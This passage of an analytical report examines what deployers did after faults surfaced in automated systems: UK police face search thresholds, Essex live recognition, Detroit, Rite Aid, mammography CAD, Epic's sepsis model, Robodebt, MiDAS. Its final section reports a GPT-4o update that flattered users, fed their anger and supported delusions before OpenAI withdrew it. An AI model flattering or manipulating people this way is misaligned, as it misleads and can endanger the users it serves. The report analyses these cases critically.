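unfit systems, and 91 withdrawals would be 29 per cent of them. If owners had quietly withdrawn another 91 without anyone updating the entry, the share would be 58 per cent. But if the database had caught only one unfit system in ten, and owners had kept all the others, it would be 3 per cent. All these assumptions are invented, but none is absurd.

*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,060 entries and found that 47, or 4.4 per cent, led to the discontinuation of a product or feature. This is close to the earlier figure of 4.3 per cent, but both counts used the same database, so their agreement is not evidence about the systems missing from it. A language model classified the responses, and it was right about 87 per cent of the time in a sample that people checked. If it wrongly reported a discontinuation in just 2 per cent of the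 entries where none occurred, about 20 of the 47 would be mistakes.

Xiao and colleagues' results are more useful for comparing responses. Owners or others changed the system's design in 112 cases, removed content or recalled a product in 121 and paid compensation in 65, while those responsible for the harm made a public statement in 541. Repair was therefore more than twice as common as discontinuation among these entries. This comparison is still rough, because a company may announce a redesign but retire a feature without saying so. The researchers add that it is often unclear whether discontinued features stay retired.

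Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, had two language models independently classify 1,400 incidents from a separate collection, the AI Incident Database. After removing those in which AI was incidental, Perez found that nothing had stopped the system in 972 of 1,213 incidents, or 80 per cent. Perez counted a system as stopped only if something interrupted the harm, not if it was withdrawn after the harm was complete, so the figure is not the share of harmful systems that stayed in service. For example, a security robot that ran into a small child at a shopping mall in 2016 counts as not stopped, although the mall took its robots off patrol within days.

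That rule may also explain why owners' decisions account for a smaller share of stops here than in Johnson and colleagues' cases. Private organisations themselves decided to stop 76 of the 241 systems, while courts and government agencies together stopped 99. Platforms or cloud providers cut off 34, and automatic technical cut-offs stopped 32.

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, Perez judged that somebody could have stopped the system and did not. This count comes closer to measuring inaction by deployers, but it is still uncertain, because the two language models initially agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60 per cent of incidents. The count may also be too low. Perez puts COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, among the 506 incidents where the missing element was legal or institutional authority, though the agencies that used it could presumably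 have stopped consulting it. But the 506 also include many deepfakes and similar content, for which there may be no deployer who could have withdrawn anything.

### Data that would give a rate

Redden and colleagues call for governments to publish registers of the automated systems they use. A register would supply the missing denominator, the number of systems in use, but calculating a shutdown rate also requires knowing when the deployer received evidence of a fault, and when and how it responded.

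Suppose a register lists 1,000 deployed systems and independent testers find 100 of them unfit. A year after each finding, the deployers have withdrawn 15, paused 10, repaired 35 and left 40 unchanged. The one-year withdrawal rate among unfit systems is 15 per cent. A system that failed its test last month should not yet count as kept, because its deployer has had little time to respond.

Deployers might have withdrawn some of the 15 systems anyway. If they also dropped 90 of the 900 systems without a known fault, because contracts ended or better products appeared, the ordinary withdrawal rate would be 10 per cent, and finding a fault would account for only about five of the 15 percentage points. None of the existing collections allows this comparison. If the register also recorded deployers' reasons, researchers could tell which of the 40 unchanged systems were left alone out of apathy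 and which as a deliberate trade-off.

The testers would have to examine every system or a random sample. If deployers tested their own systems, the careful deployers would report the most faults, and those that never looked for faults would appear to have none.

The US federal government has come closest to producing a count of withdrawn AI systems. Its inventory of AI uses grew from roughly 2,133 in 2024 to more than 3,600 in 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*. Agencies classed 445 of the uses as "high-impact" (GovExec, 2026). They had until 3 April 2026 to end these uses or bring them into line with minimum safeguards, such as testing before deployment and a way for people to appeal.

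According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the Department of Veterans Affairs reported that its 90 deployed high-impact uses complied, and that it had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. Those four are about 4 per cent of a list of 94 real systems, but that still isn't a shutdown rate for unfit systems, because a tool can comply and work badly, or fall short only because it lacks an appeals process. The Department of Labor said that it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short, but didn't give a number. Several departments had published no update, including Health and Human Services, which had more AI uses than any other agency.

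Some agencies avoided the choice between compliance and termination by reclassifying systems. The Department of Energy reclassified two deployed uses, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, as not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements. That may well have been the right classification for general office software. But a withdrawal rate calculated only from systems still labelled high-impact would omit any that an agency had reclassified and kept. To include them, researchers would need to follow each system from the date of the first finding, even if its classification later changed.

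## Face recognition systems after a fault was found

Two British and two American organisations using face recognition had some evidence that their systems were picking out innocent people or treating groups unequally, and each responded differently. Britain's police chiefs raised the threshold on their national face search, then lowered it again within weeks. Essex Police stopped scanning faces in the street for at least seven months. Detroit's police kept their system but reportedly search far less often, and Rite Aid switched its system off. The cases can be compared by when each organisation learned of the fault, who could have stopped the system, what the organisation did, and why.

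### How British police raised a threshold and lowered it again

Police make about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database. The Home Office buys the software from Cognitec. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered the threshold change. Each force decides how often to search.

The first warning came in 2022, when the Home Office tested a search algorithm it had updated the year before. The tests found that the new version returned seven times as many correct matches. Wilding and Boffey report that the tests also found more false positives among women than men, and differences between racial groups. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the government commissioned independent tests in winter 2023, while it was working to increase the number of searches. In September 2024, police chiefs learned that the software was more likely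 to suggest a wrong match when the probe image showed a woman, a Black person or somebody aged 40 or under.

The council then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The change also cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit", and the council reversed its decision.

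Sources date the reversal differently. Wilding and Boffey, who worked from the council's own documents, say it came the month after the order, which many readers will take to mean October 2024. Biometric Update, summarising the HMICFRS inspection, says the council told chief constables about the higher threshold in November 2024 and lowered it later that month. Both accounts can be right if the council gave the order in October and forces heard about it in November. If it gave the order in September, one of the dates is wrong. Either way, the police had given up the higher threshold within about three months of learning of the bias.

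The public found out a year later. The Home Office published the full test report on 4 December 2025, and Wilding and Boffey revealed the reversal the following week. The data protection regulator had learned of the bias only shortly before publication. The same algorithm was still in use in November 2026, at settings that Big Brother Watch described as biased.

### Error rates by group

The National Physical Laboratory broke its results down by ethnicity and sex. The table gives the share of searches that returned a wrong candidate when the person in the probe image was not in the gallery.

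| Person in the probe image | Threshold 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |

News reports often quote the finding that searches for Black women produce false positives almost 100 times as often as searches for White women. That ratio was measured at a threshold of 0.80, where the rate for White women was so small that another test could easily have produced a ratio of 50 or 200. The ratio also depends heavily on the threshold, falling to about 12 to 1 at 0.75 and about 5 to 1 at 0.70. But as the ratio falls, the gap between the two rates widens from about 10 percentage points to 35 and then 57. A police force could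 therefore lower its threshold and truthfully say that the ratio had improved, even though far more searches for Black women now returned a wrong candidate.

The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police use, but it seems to have been about 0.80 or below, where the differences between groups are large. According to the Home Office's summary, the software has an over 99 per cent chance of returning the true match at the police's operational setting, if the gallery contains one. In the laboratory's test, that rate was 99.0 per cent at 0.80 and higher at lower thresholds, but only 97.4 per cent at 0.85.

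The people at risk are those whose photographs the software returns by mistake, and they usually belong to the same group as the person in the probe image. The laboratory worked out who would wrongly appear at the top of the list if the probe images had the same mix of people as police arrests. Of the people arrested in these six groups, about 1 per cent were Black women and 7 per cent were Asian men. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would be 9 per cent of the wrong top candidates and Asian men 27 per cent.

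These figures may not hold for the real database. The test gallery contained about 30,000 pictures from each of the six groups. If the 19 million custody photographs follow the mix of arrests, the national gallery has roughly 190,000 pictures of Black women, about six times as many as the test, and 13 million of White men, more than 400 times as many. Because a larger gallery contains more lookalikes, real searches probably produce more false positives for every group than the table shows, and many more for White men. The gap between groups may therefore be narrower.

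### What the forces lost when fewer searches returned a match

The fall from 56 to 14 per cent was the forces' main evidence against the higher threshold. It does not measure how many correct matches they lost, because a potential match is any face that scores above the threshold, right or wrong. Two very different situations would produce the same fall. The figures below are invented, except for the rates in the first column at which the software finds people, which come from the laboratory's results at 0.80 and 0.90.

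| Per 1,000 searches | Few people in the gallery, clear pictures | Many people in the gallery, poor pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Person is in the gallery | 152 | 500 |
| Lower threshold returns the right person | 151 | 450 |
| Lower threshold returns only wrong people | 409 | 110 |
| Higher threshold returns the right person | 140 | 140 |
| Higher threshold returns only wrong people | 0 | 0 |

In the first situation, the higher threshold costs the police 11 right people and spares them 409 searches that lead only to the wrong ones. In the second, it costs them 310 right people and spares them 110 such searches. At 25,000 searches a month, the police would lose either about 275 correct matches a month or 7,750. The first would be a small price for removing most of the bias, and the second a very heavy one. (The first situation requires a false positive rate of nearly 50 per cent, far above anything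 the laboratory found at 0.80, but the real gallery is about 100 times the size of the laboratory's.)

Figures from Scotland make the second situation less likely. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner reports that Police Scotland made 3,813 searches of the national database in 2023–24 and got 57 positive matches or leads, or about 15 per 1,000 searches. A force with so few leads could not lose 310 useful ones per 1,000 searches. Other forces may do better, though, and some leads may go unrecorded.

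The police could have estimated how many correct matches they would lose by using the higher threshold. They needed a sample of old searches in which detectives had later confirmed that a candidate was the right person, and the similarity score of each of those candidates. If 90 out of 100 scored above the higher threshold, the police would have lost about a tenth of their correct matches by using it. But HMICFRS found that forces seldom kept good enough records to know what their searches contributed.

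A higher threshold also creates a different inequality. At 0.90 the software produced no false positives in the test, but it found 97.9 per cent of the Asian people in the gallery, 91.3 per cent of the White people and 86.9 per cent of the Black people, including 83.0 per cent of the Black men. Raising the threshold would have reduced the risk of false matches, which was highest for innocent Black women, but the police would have been more likely to miss guilty Black men than other guilty people.

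### The case for keeping the search, and the critics' reply

The Home Office defends face search by saying that it helps to catch dangerous people and that the software makes no decisions, because an operator and an investigating officer review every potential match. After the test results, the police reissued their guidance and training to remind operators of these checks.

There is a sensible argument for a low match threshold. The first stage of any two-stage search should lean towards including too many people, because a reviewer can reject a wrong face but cannot recover a culprit whom the software never returned. If reviewers were good at rejecting wrong faces, a low threshold would do little harm.

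The laboratory did not test the reviewers, and people are poor at telling strangers apart when software has picked the strangers for their resemblance. Even good reviewers would leave the inequality in place if they were equally good at rejecting false matches for every group. Suppose they catch 80 per cent of false matches in each group. At the 0.80 setting, the share of searches that end in a false match would fall from 9.9 to about 2 per cent for Black women and from 0.1 to 0.02 per cent for White women. Far fewer innocent people would come under suspicion, but the rate for Black women would still be about 100 times the rate for White women.

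The figure of over 99 per cent is also easy to misread, because it covers only searches for people who are in the gallery. A system could list the right person among a hundred wrong ones in every such search and still score perfectly.

According to the council's documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. Several police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee forces, said in a statement from their association (APCC, 2025) that the absence of known harm was due more to luck than design. They also complained that nobody had told the affected communities about the failures, which had been known for some time. Forces do not know how many people they questioned because of a false match, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that little harm occurred. Alvi Choudhury's solicitor has since described one wrongful arrest that followed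 a match in the database.

Pete Fussey, who studied London's live trials, gave Wilding and Boffey the critics' main objection, which is that if forces find the tool useful only at a setting that produces biased results, it may be useful only to people who accept the bias. The reply depends on how many of the lost matches were correct, which nobody has published. If most were wrong, Fussey is right that the lower threshold also wastes police time, but if many were correct, some victims of crime are better off because the council changed its mind.

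### Apathy or a trade-off

The police chiefs made two decisions about the evidence in about three months. They deliberately reversed the first, and wrote down why they accepted more bias in return for more leads.

But they seem to have counted only the lost matches. The documents that Wilding and Boffey quote give figures for those but describe the effect on innocent people only in general terms. The documents also don't mention a compromise. On the laboratory's images, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 cut false positives for Black women from 9.9 per cent to 1.2 per cent, and the software still found 97.4 per cent of people in the gallery. The council could also have kept the higher threshold for shoplifting and allowed a lower one for murder. Its deliberations are mostly secret, so it may have considered such options.

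Whether it is reasonable to keep a faulty system depends greatly on how long the deployer expects to use it. By December 2025 the Home Office had bought a replacement from another company, Idemia, and planned to test it in police work early in 2026. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that, on the same pictures and across a range of thresholds, the new algorithm found everybody who was in the gallery and returned no wrong candidates for any group.

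The new algorithm made no errors in about 3,900 searches against a set of 180,000 photographs, but its true error rate could still be as high as one in 1,300. The national database holds 19 million photographs. If false positives rise in proportion to the size of the database, there could be up to about eight wrong results per 100 searches of it. Even so, the new algorithm did much better than the old one under the same conditions.

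The new system was due to start in 2026. In November of that year, HMICFRS recommended that the Home Office have it running by December 2027. If the Home Office meets that date, the police will have used the old algorithm for 39 months after learning of its bias. It is much harder to justify tolerating a fault for 39 months than for three. A careful deployer would have reviewed the threshold each time the date slipped. Biometric Update reported in August 2026 that the Home Office and the council had instead told the data protection regulator about extra training, reports to oversight bodies, equality assessments and the planned replacement.

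Upgrading the software may have been a quicker repair. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the database ran version 5.5, from 2020, when version 5.9 was already out. Cognitec says its upgrades have significantly reduced bias. It has an interest in saying so, but tests by NIST partly support the claim. The false match rate for the worst-affected group, West African women aged 65 and over, fell from 1.9 per cent in a 2018 version to 0.5 per cent in a 2024 version. But these were not the versions the police had or could have bought, so the benefit of upgrading is uncertain.

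If nobody at the Home Office considered an upgrade, that would be closer to apathy than anything the police chiefs did. But the department may have chosen not to upgrade. A department that expects a new system within months will see money spent on the old one as wasted, and may still think so after several delays.

### Essex Police and its pause

Essex Police uses live face recognition. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* explains that forces choose their own thresholds for this technology, and that Essex has used a setting of 55 since August 2024. Essex could also stop using the technology at any time, without asking the Home Office or 42 other forces.

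Campaigners criticised Essex Police's use of live facial recognition before the force's own evidence showed problems with it. According to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*, Big Brother Watch obtained the force's equality assessment in May 2025 and found that it relied on tests of other companies' algorithms. The assessment's threshold of "0.6 or above" also came from a test of software that Essex did not use.

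By then the force had commissioned the University of Cambridge to study its system. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* describes an experiment with paid actors, some of whom were on the watchlist. At the force's usual threshold, the system recognised 50.7 per cent of those on the watchlist and very rarely picked out the wrong person. It was more likely to recognise men than women, and Black participants than other participants.

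Essex last used the cameras on 26 August 2025. The force says it paused because the study indicated a potential bias, and that it asked the software's supplier, Corsight, to review the results and try to update the product. It does not seem to have announced the pause, which became public in March 2026 when the data protection regulator published an audit it had carried out in November. Biometric Update later reported that Essex paused for the audit, but the force's explanation fits the dates better.

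A second test appeared to contradict the first. The National Physical Laboratory (2026) tested the Corsight software on face images collected in 2022. The software correctly identified 89 per cent of people overall. The rate ranged from 86 per cent for White men to 94 per cent for Black men, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The force described this as showing no relevant bias.

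The two tests disagree less than that implies, because both found the highest rate among Black people. If the laboratory used the same 51 Black men and 86 White men as in its test of the national search, and counted each man once, the margin of error on the eight-point gap is about ten points in either direction, so the true gap could be zero or as large as 18 points. The laboratory's test was therefore too small to clear the system. It also used stored images, while Cambridge tested the cameras as Essex had set them up. This difference may explain why one study found that the software recognised 89 per cent of people and the other only about half.

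The national database search returned more innocent people from some groups than from others. The Essex system rarely flagged innocent people, but it was more likely to catch a wanted Black person than a wanted White person. That is unfair and can make offending by one group look more common than it is, but most people would still prefer it to a system that puts innocent people under suspicion. Essex paused its system, while the police chiefs kept using the national search even though its fault was more serious.

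Essex Police started using live facial recognition cameras again in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* gives figures for the first 22 deployments, taken from a company announcement.

| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 353,000 |
| Alerts | 173 |
| Interventions by officers | 143 |
| Arrests | 57 |
| Reported false positives | 0 |

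If the last figure is right, the actual false positive rate is very probably below one in 118,000 faces, far lower than the one in 1,000 that police guidance considers acceptable. But officers did not intervene after 30 of the alerts, and the article does not explain how anyone confirmed that those 30 were correct.

More importantly, the figures do not measure the fault that caused the pause. When the cameras fail to recognise a wanted person, there is no record of the miss, so the force cannot tell from arrests whether the system misses White people more often than Black people. To find out, it would have to repeat the experiment with actors. In its statement, the force mentions revised policies and procedures but no completed software update. Essex may have resumed using the system with the same fault, or there may never have been a fault.

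### Detroit's restriction and Rite Aid's withdrawal

In the two American cases, the evidence came from people the systems had harmed. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after a face search matched him to a shoplifter. He sued, and in June 2024 the city settled and agreed that officers may not arrest anyone based only on a face match and a line-up. The police department and the city could have adopted that rule at any time in those four and a half years.

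OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* reports a total of three wrongful arrests and a 91 per cent drop in searches since 2023. The 91 per cent figure is only a rough indication, because the page is an AI-generated summary of news coverage and includes a statement that no harm has been reported, which seems to contradict the three wrongful arrests. The comparison starts the year before the settlement, so part of the drop may have come from earlier lawsuits and bad publicity, or from detectives losing interest.

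A 91 per cent drop in searches would prevent 91 per cent of wrongful arrests only if the abandoned searches were as risky as the rest. The risk fell further if detectives first gave up searching with blurred pictures, and less if they gave up searches for minor crimes but kept using poor images in murder cases. British forces found it intolerable to lose three-quarters of their potential matches, yet Detroit's large police department has apparently managed with less than a tenth of its former searches. The reported figures do not show whether it solved fewer crimes as a result.

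Rite Aid could have stopped using its system more easily than any police force, because it did not need face searches to sell medicines. It is hard to say when the company learned of the fault. Staff who confronted the wrong customers knew about individual mistakes, but the company had no procedure for tracking them, so errors could continue for eight years without an executive having to explain the total.

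The company said it had stopped using the software in July 2020, after the news agency Reuters presented it with the findings of an investigation. The US Federal Trade Commission imposed its five-year ban in December 2023. The ban only prevented the company from starting again, so it does not count as a shutdown by a regulator. It may still influence other retailers, who now know that a regulator can ban them from using such software.

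### Why the four responses differed

| | National face search | Essex Police | Detroit police | Rite Aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of the fault | Tests in 2022 and 2024 | Experiment in 2025 | Wrongful arrests | False alerts that nobody tracked |
| Who could stop it | Home Office, chiefs' council, and each force for its own searches | The force | The department and the city | The company |
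| Response | Partial repair, reversed within weeks; replacement ordered | Pause of at least seven months | Restriction | Withdrawal |
| Reason, stated or apparent | Too few leads | Potential bias | Lawsuits | Press investigation |

The severity of the fault does not explain the differences. If it did, Essex would have acted more slowly than the police chiefs. Those two are the most useful of the four to compare, because both were British police bodies with the same legal duty to treat people equally, and both acted on tests that the authorities had commissioned themselves.

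The theory that a system is harder to switch off when doing so would disrupt more work fits better. Essex gave up an occasional operation that produces two or three arrests each time. Turning off the national search would have affected investigations already under way in every force in the country. The theory that divided responsibility delays a shutdown also partly fits. Essex had both the evidence and the power to act on it. The national system had an owner, a council and dozens of users, and the council reversed its decision because users complained. But the council acted quickly both times, so nobody was waiting for someone else to decide.

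Outside pressure also explains some of the difference. Essex was already facing public criticism of its equality assessment when it paused, Rite Aid faced a news story, and Detroit faced lawsuits. The police chiefs faced none of these in November 2024, because hardly anybody outside the police and the Home Office knew about the test results. The only complaints came from forces that wanted their matches back. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced an independent watchdog for such systems, which could help only if somebody tells it about a fault in time.

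The national search stayed in service after December 2025 despite the newspaper story, the commissioners' statement and the data protection regulator's complaint. By then the Home Office could answer critics by pointing to a replacement that had passed its tests but was not yet in use.

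## Medical, welfare and general-purpose AI systems after a fault was found

The face search that British police kept using at least produced some leads. American clinics spent years using software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms, although large studies found that it did not help radiologists find more cancers.

### Computer-aided detection on mammograms

The software, called computer-aided detection or CAD, dates from the 1990s and works quite differently from current AI. It marks areas of a mammogram that may be abnormal, and a radiologist decides whether any of them justifies calling the woman back for more tests. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* reports that US regulators approved CAD in 1998, that Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, was paying for it by 2002, and that clinics used it on 74 per cent of mammograms in 2008. (AuntMinnie's *CAD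 ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* dates the Medicare payments to 2001.)

In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues published a study of CAD in ordinary practice. It covered 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities, seven of which started using CAD during the study.

| At the facilities that adopted CAD | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.4% | 84.0% |
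| Share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Share of positive results that were cancer | 4.1% | 3.2% |

Biopsies rose by 19.7 per cent. The improvement in detecting cancer was small enough to be due to chance, but suppose it was real. About 55 of every 10,000 mammograms in the study came from women who turned out to have cancer, so using CAD on 10,000 mammograms would have found

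55 × 0.036 ≈ 2

more cancers, and caused

9,945 × 0.030 ≈ 298

more false alarms, or about 150 for each extra cancer.

In 2007 a clinic could reasonably have waited for more evidence. Only seven facilities had adopted CAD, and their radiologists were new to it. A British trial by Gilbert and colleagues (2008) was also encouraging, because one reader with CAD found 198 of 227 cancers and two readers without it found 199. But British screening normally uses two readers, so CAD could replace the second, whereas American clinics mostly used one reader and added CAD.

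The later American evidence was harder to dismiss. Fenton's follow-up in 2011 again found more false alarms with CAD, and it found no gain in the share of cancers detected and no sign that CAD caught tumours earlier. In 2015, Constance Lehman and colleagues reported on 625,625 mammograms. Radiologists detected 85.3 per cent of cancers with CAD and 87.3 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and others without it did significantly worse with it. They may have paid less attention to areas the software left unmarked, which would be an omission error. However, the study did not assign mammograms at random, so the difference may have another cause.

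By September 2015, clinics were using computer-aided detection (CAD) on more than 90 per cent of American mammograms, at a cost of at least $400 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-tech mammogram tool doesn’t boost cancer detection, study shows* (2015).

The way insurers paid for CAD probably helps to explain this. The Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute (2015), where some of Lehman's co-authors worked, put Medicare's payment at $7 per examination, about a third of what many private insurers paid. A clinic that screened 5,000 women on Medicare and 5,000 with such private insurance would therefore have received

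5,000 × $7 + 5,000 × $21 = $140,000

a year for running CAD. It had to pay for the software out of that, but insurers covered the extra tests and the women bore the worry. Radiologists may also have feared a lawsuit over a cancer that CAD would have marked. These motives are inferences. Masud, Al-Rei and Lokker (2019), in *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*, point out that many researchers had studied CAD's accuracy but largely overlooked how clinics put it into practice.

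Medical Xpress' *Researcher advocates ending Medicare coverage of controversial mammography tool* (2015) reports that Fenton responded to Lehman's results by urging Medicare to stop paying for computer-aided detection (CAD). In 2017, ten years after Fenton's first study, Medicare merged the CAD fee into its general payment for a mammogram. Clinics then earned nothing extra by running CAD, but those that already owned it had little reason to remove it.

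These results do not apply to current AI for mammograms. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of more than 100,000 women, it found 29 per cent more cancers than standard double reading, without an increase in cancers that were diagnosed between screenings.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can kill a patient within days, and early antibiotics improve the chances of survival. Epic, whose software holds patient records for many American hospitals, offered them a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis and can alert staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before anyone outside the company had published a large test of it.

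Wong and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Given a randomly chosen patient with sepsis and another without, a useful model should nearly always give the patient with sepsis the higher score. Epic had reported that its model did so 76 to 83 per cent of the time. In Michigan it did so 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

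At a threshold within the range that Epic recommended, the model would have flagged 6,971 stays, or 18 per cent of them. It caught 843 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis and missed the other 1,709. In only 183 of the cases it caught had doctors failed to give antibiotics promptly, so staff would have had to respond to about

6,971 / 183 ≈ 38

flagged patients to find one whom the alert might have helped.

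A later study at the same hospital by Kamran and colleagues (2024) suggests that the model could look much better in some tests because it was picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. When the researchers counted scores from the whole stay, the model ranked patients correctly 87 per cent of the time. This fell to 62 per cent with only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53 per cent with only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture.

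Epic objected that Wong and colleagues had not tuned the model to their hospital, which customers were supposed to do. In October 2022, about 16 months after the study appeared, the company released a revised version that changed the definition of when sepsis begins and depended less on doctors' orders for antibiotics. Epic also advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. The revision was a repair, but it also shifted much of the testing to hospitals, some of which have no data scientists.

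Michigan's hospital had switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, more than a year before Wong and colleagues published, because patients with Covid-19 were setting off too many of them. That fits the prediction that deployers act quickly when errors burden their own staff. Nurses notice every false alarm but not an alarm that fails to sound, so the 1,709 missed cases would have caused far fewer complaints about the software. Turning off the alerts was also easy because doctors and nurses already watched for sepsis without them.

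Many hospitals now say they check such models. Nong and colleagues (2025) found that 65 per cent of American hospitals used predictive models in 2023. Of these, 61 per cent had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44 per cent had tested for bias. In a US government survey covering 2024, 79 per cent of hospitals with predictive AI reported evaluating or monitoring it after installation. Both sets of figures rely on hospitals' own reports, and a hospital that checked one model out of 20 could truthfully answer yes. Neither survey reports how many models hospitals retired.

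A model that works when a hospital installs it can get worse without anybody changing it, so a single test is not enough. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation and found that none kept the performance it had shown in testing. Their *calibration* usually worsened first. A model is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 20 per cent risk, about 20 per cent fall ill. If only 10 per cent do, the model may still rank patients in the right order, but an alert set to go off at 20 per cent will sound for many patients whose real risk is only 10 per cent.

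The decline was linked more closely to changes in how staff recorded and delivered data than to changes in the patients. Missing or late data also gave earlier warning than patients' outcomes, which can take months to reach the records, so a hospital could notice trouble sooner by tracking missing data. But four systems in one organisation are a small sample, and Kopanitsa excluded any that the hospital had retrained or adjusted, so the study shows only what happens to models that nobody repairs. It doesn't measure how often hospitals leave models unrepaired.

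### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid benefits, is the best-documented case of officials continuing despite warnings. Like MiDAS, a fraud detection system in Michigan, it used fixed rules that people had written, not machine learning. Both systems are still informative because their faults were easy to understand. An organisation that keeps a faulty neural network can say that nobody knew how the network reached its answers, but anyone who read Robodebt's central rule could work out when it would fail.

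Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures. Robodebt divided annual income evenly across the year and compared the result with what the person had declared. Suppose that somebody earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. The average is $1,000 a fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden $1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100, the false debt is

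13 × 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $5,850.

(The benefit rule here is simplified.) The person then had to prove the debt wrong, often with payslips from years before. Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 such discrepancies a year themselves, whereas the automated scheme started about 20,000 cases a week at its height.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers in the social services department advise that averaging does not fit the law |
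| 2015 | The government approves the scheme, after officials drop the warning from the proposal |
| 2016 | The scheme goes into full operation |
| From March 2017 | A tribunal member repeatedly rules that averages do not prove a debt |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm gives draft advice that the method is unlawful |
| November 2019 | The government stops raising debts from averages alone, and a court declares one such debt invalid |
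| May 2020 | The government promises to repay A$721 million |

Nearly five years passed between the first legal warning and the end of the practice. The government did not appeal against the tribunal rulings, though an appeal might have produced a binding judgment, and the tribunal did not publish them. Officials never asked the law firm to finalise its draft advice. The 2023 royal commission into Robodebt criticised this habit of leaving unwelcome advice in draft.

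Officials acted in ways that kept the question from reaching anyone who would have to answer it. This was easier because one department ran the scheme and another was responsible for the law behind it. The officials' conduct was not apathy in the narrow sense, because they made several decisions about the evidence. It was not a proper trade-off either, because nobody weighed the expected savings against the harm of demanding money that people did not owe.

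Officials wanted Robodebt to survive because they expected it to save money, but the royal commission found that it cost the government more than it brought in. In 2021, a judge who approved a settlement put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. In 2025, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. Two mothers told the commission that their sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

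### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS in October 2013. The system compared what workers and employers had reported and sent the worker a questionnaire about any discrepancy. The questionnaire often went to an online account that people no longer checked after finding work. If the worker did not answer within about ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud without human review. It also wrongly spread earnings evenly over a period, as Robodebt did. The penalty was four times the disputed amount, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

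Workers sued in April 2015, and the agency stopped these fully automatic findings that summer, after about 22 months. It later reviewed the fraud findings from that period.

| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

That is roughly 44,000 false findings of fraud. The often-quoted error rate of 93 per cent comes from an earlier, partial review. Human involvement was a poor safeguard, since staff signed off on nearly 10,000 false accusations. The error rate in the bottom row is lower, but this does not prove that staff caught half of the errors, because the agency had not divided the cases at random.

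The agency kept MiDAS but repaired the process by requiring people to make the fraud findings. Going back to the old system would have been difficult, because the state had replaced its decades-old computer system and laid off several hundred staff. In 2022, seven years after it stopped the automatic findings, the state agreed to pay $20 million in a settlement.

### GPT-4o and the flattering update

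OpenAI withdrew a faulty update to ChatGPT within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the timeline. The company began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the chatbot's main model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) reports that it also supported delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

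OpenAI had some evidence of the fault before it released the update. Expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the model did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and user feedback, and later called that the wrong decision. It says the testers did not explicitly flag flattery. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites a harsher account from the New York Times, in which an internal team warned specifically about flattery and managers overruled it because they cared more about how often users came back. OpenAI reversed the update five days after the first users received it.

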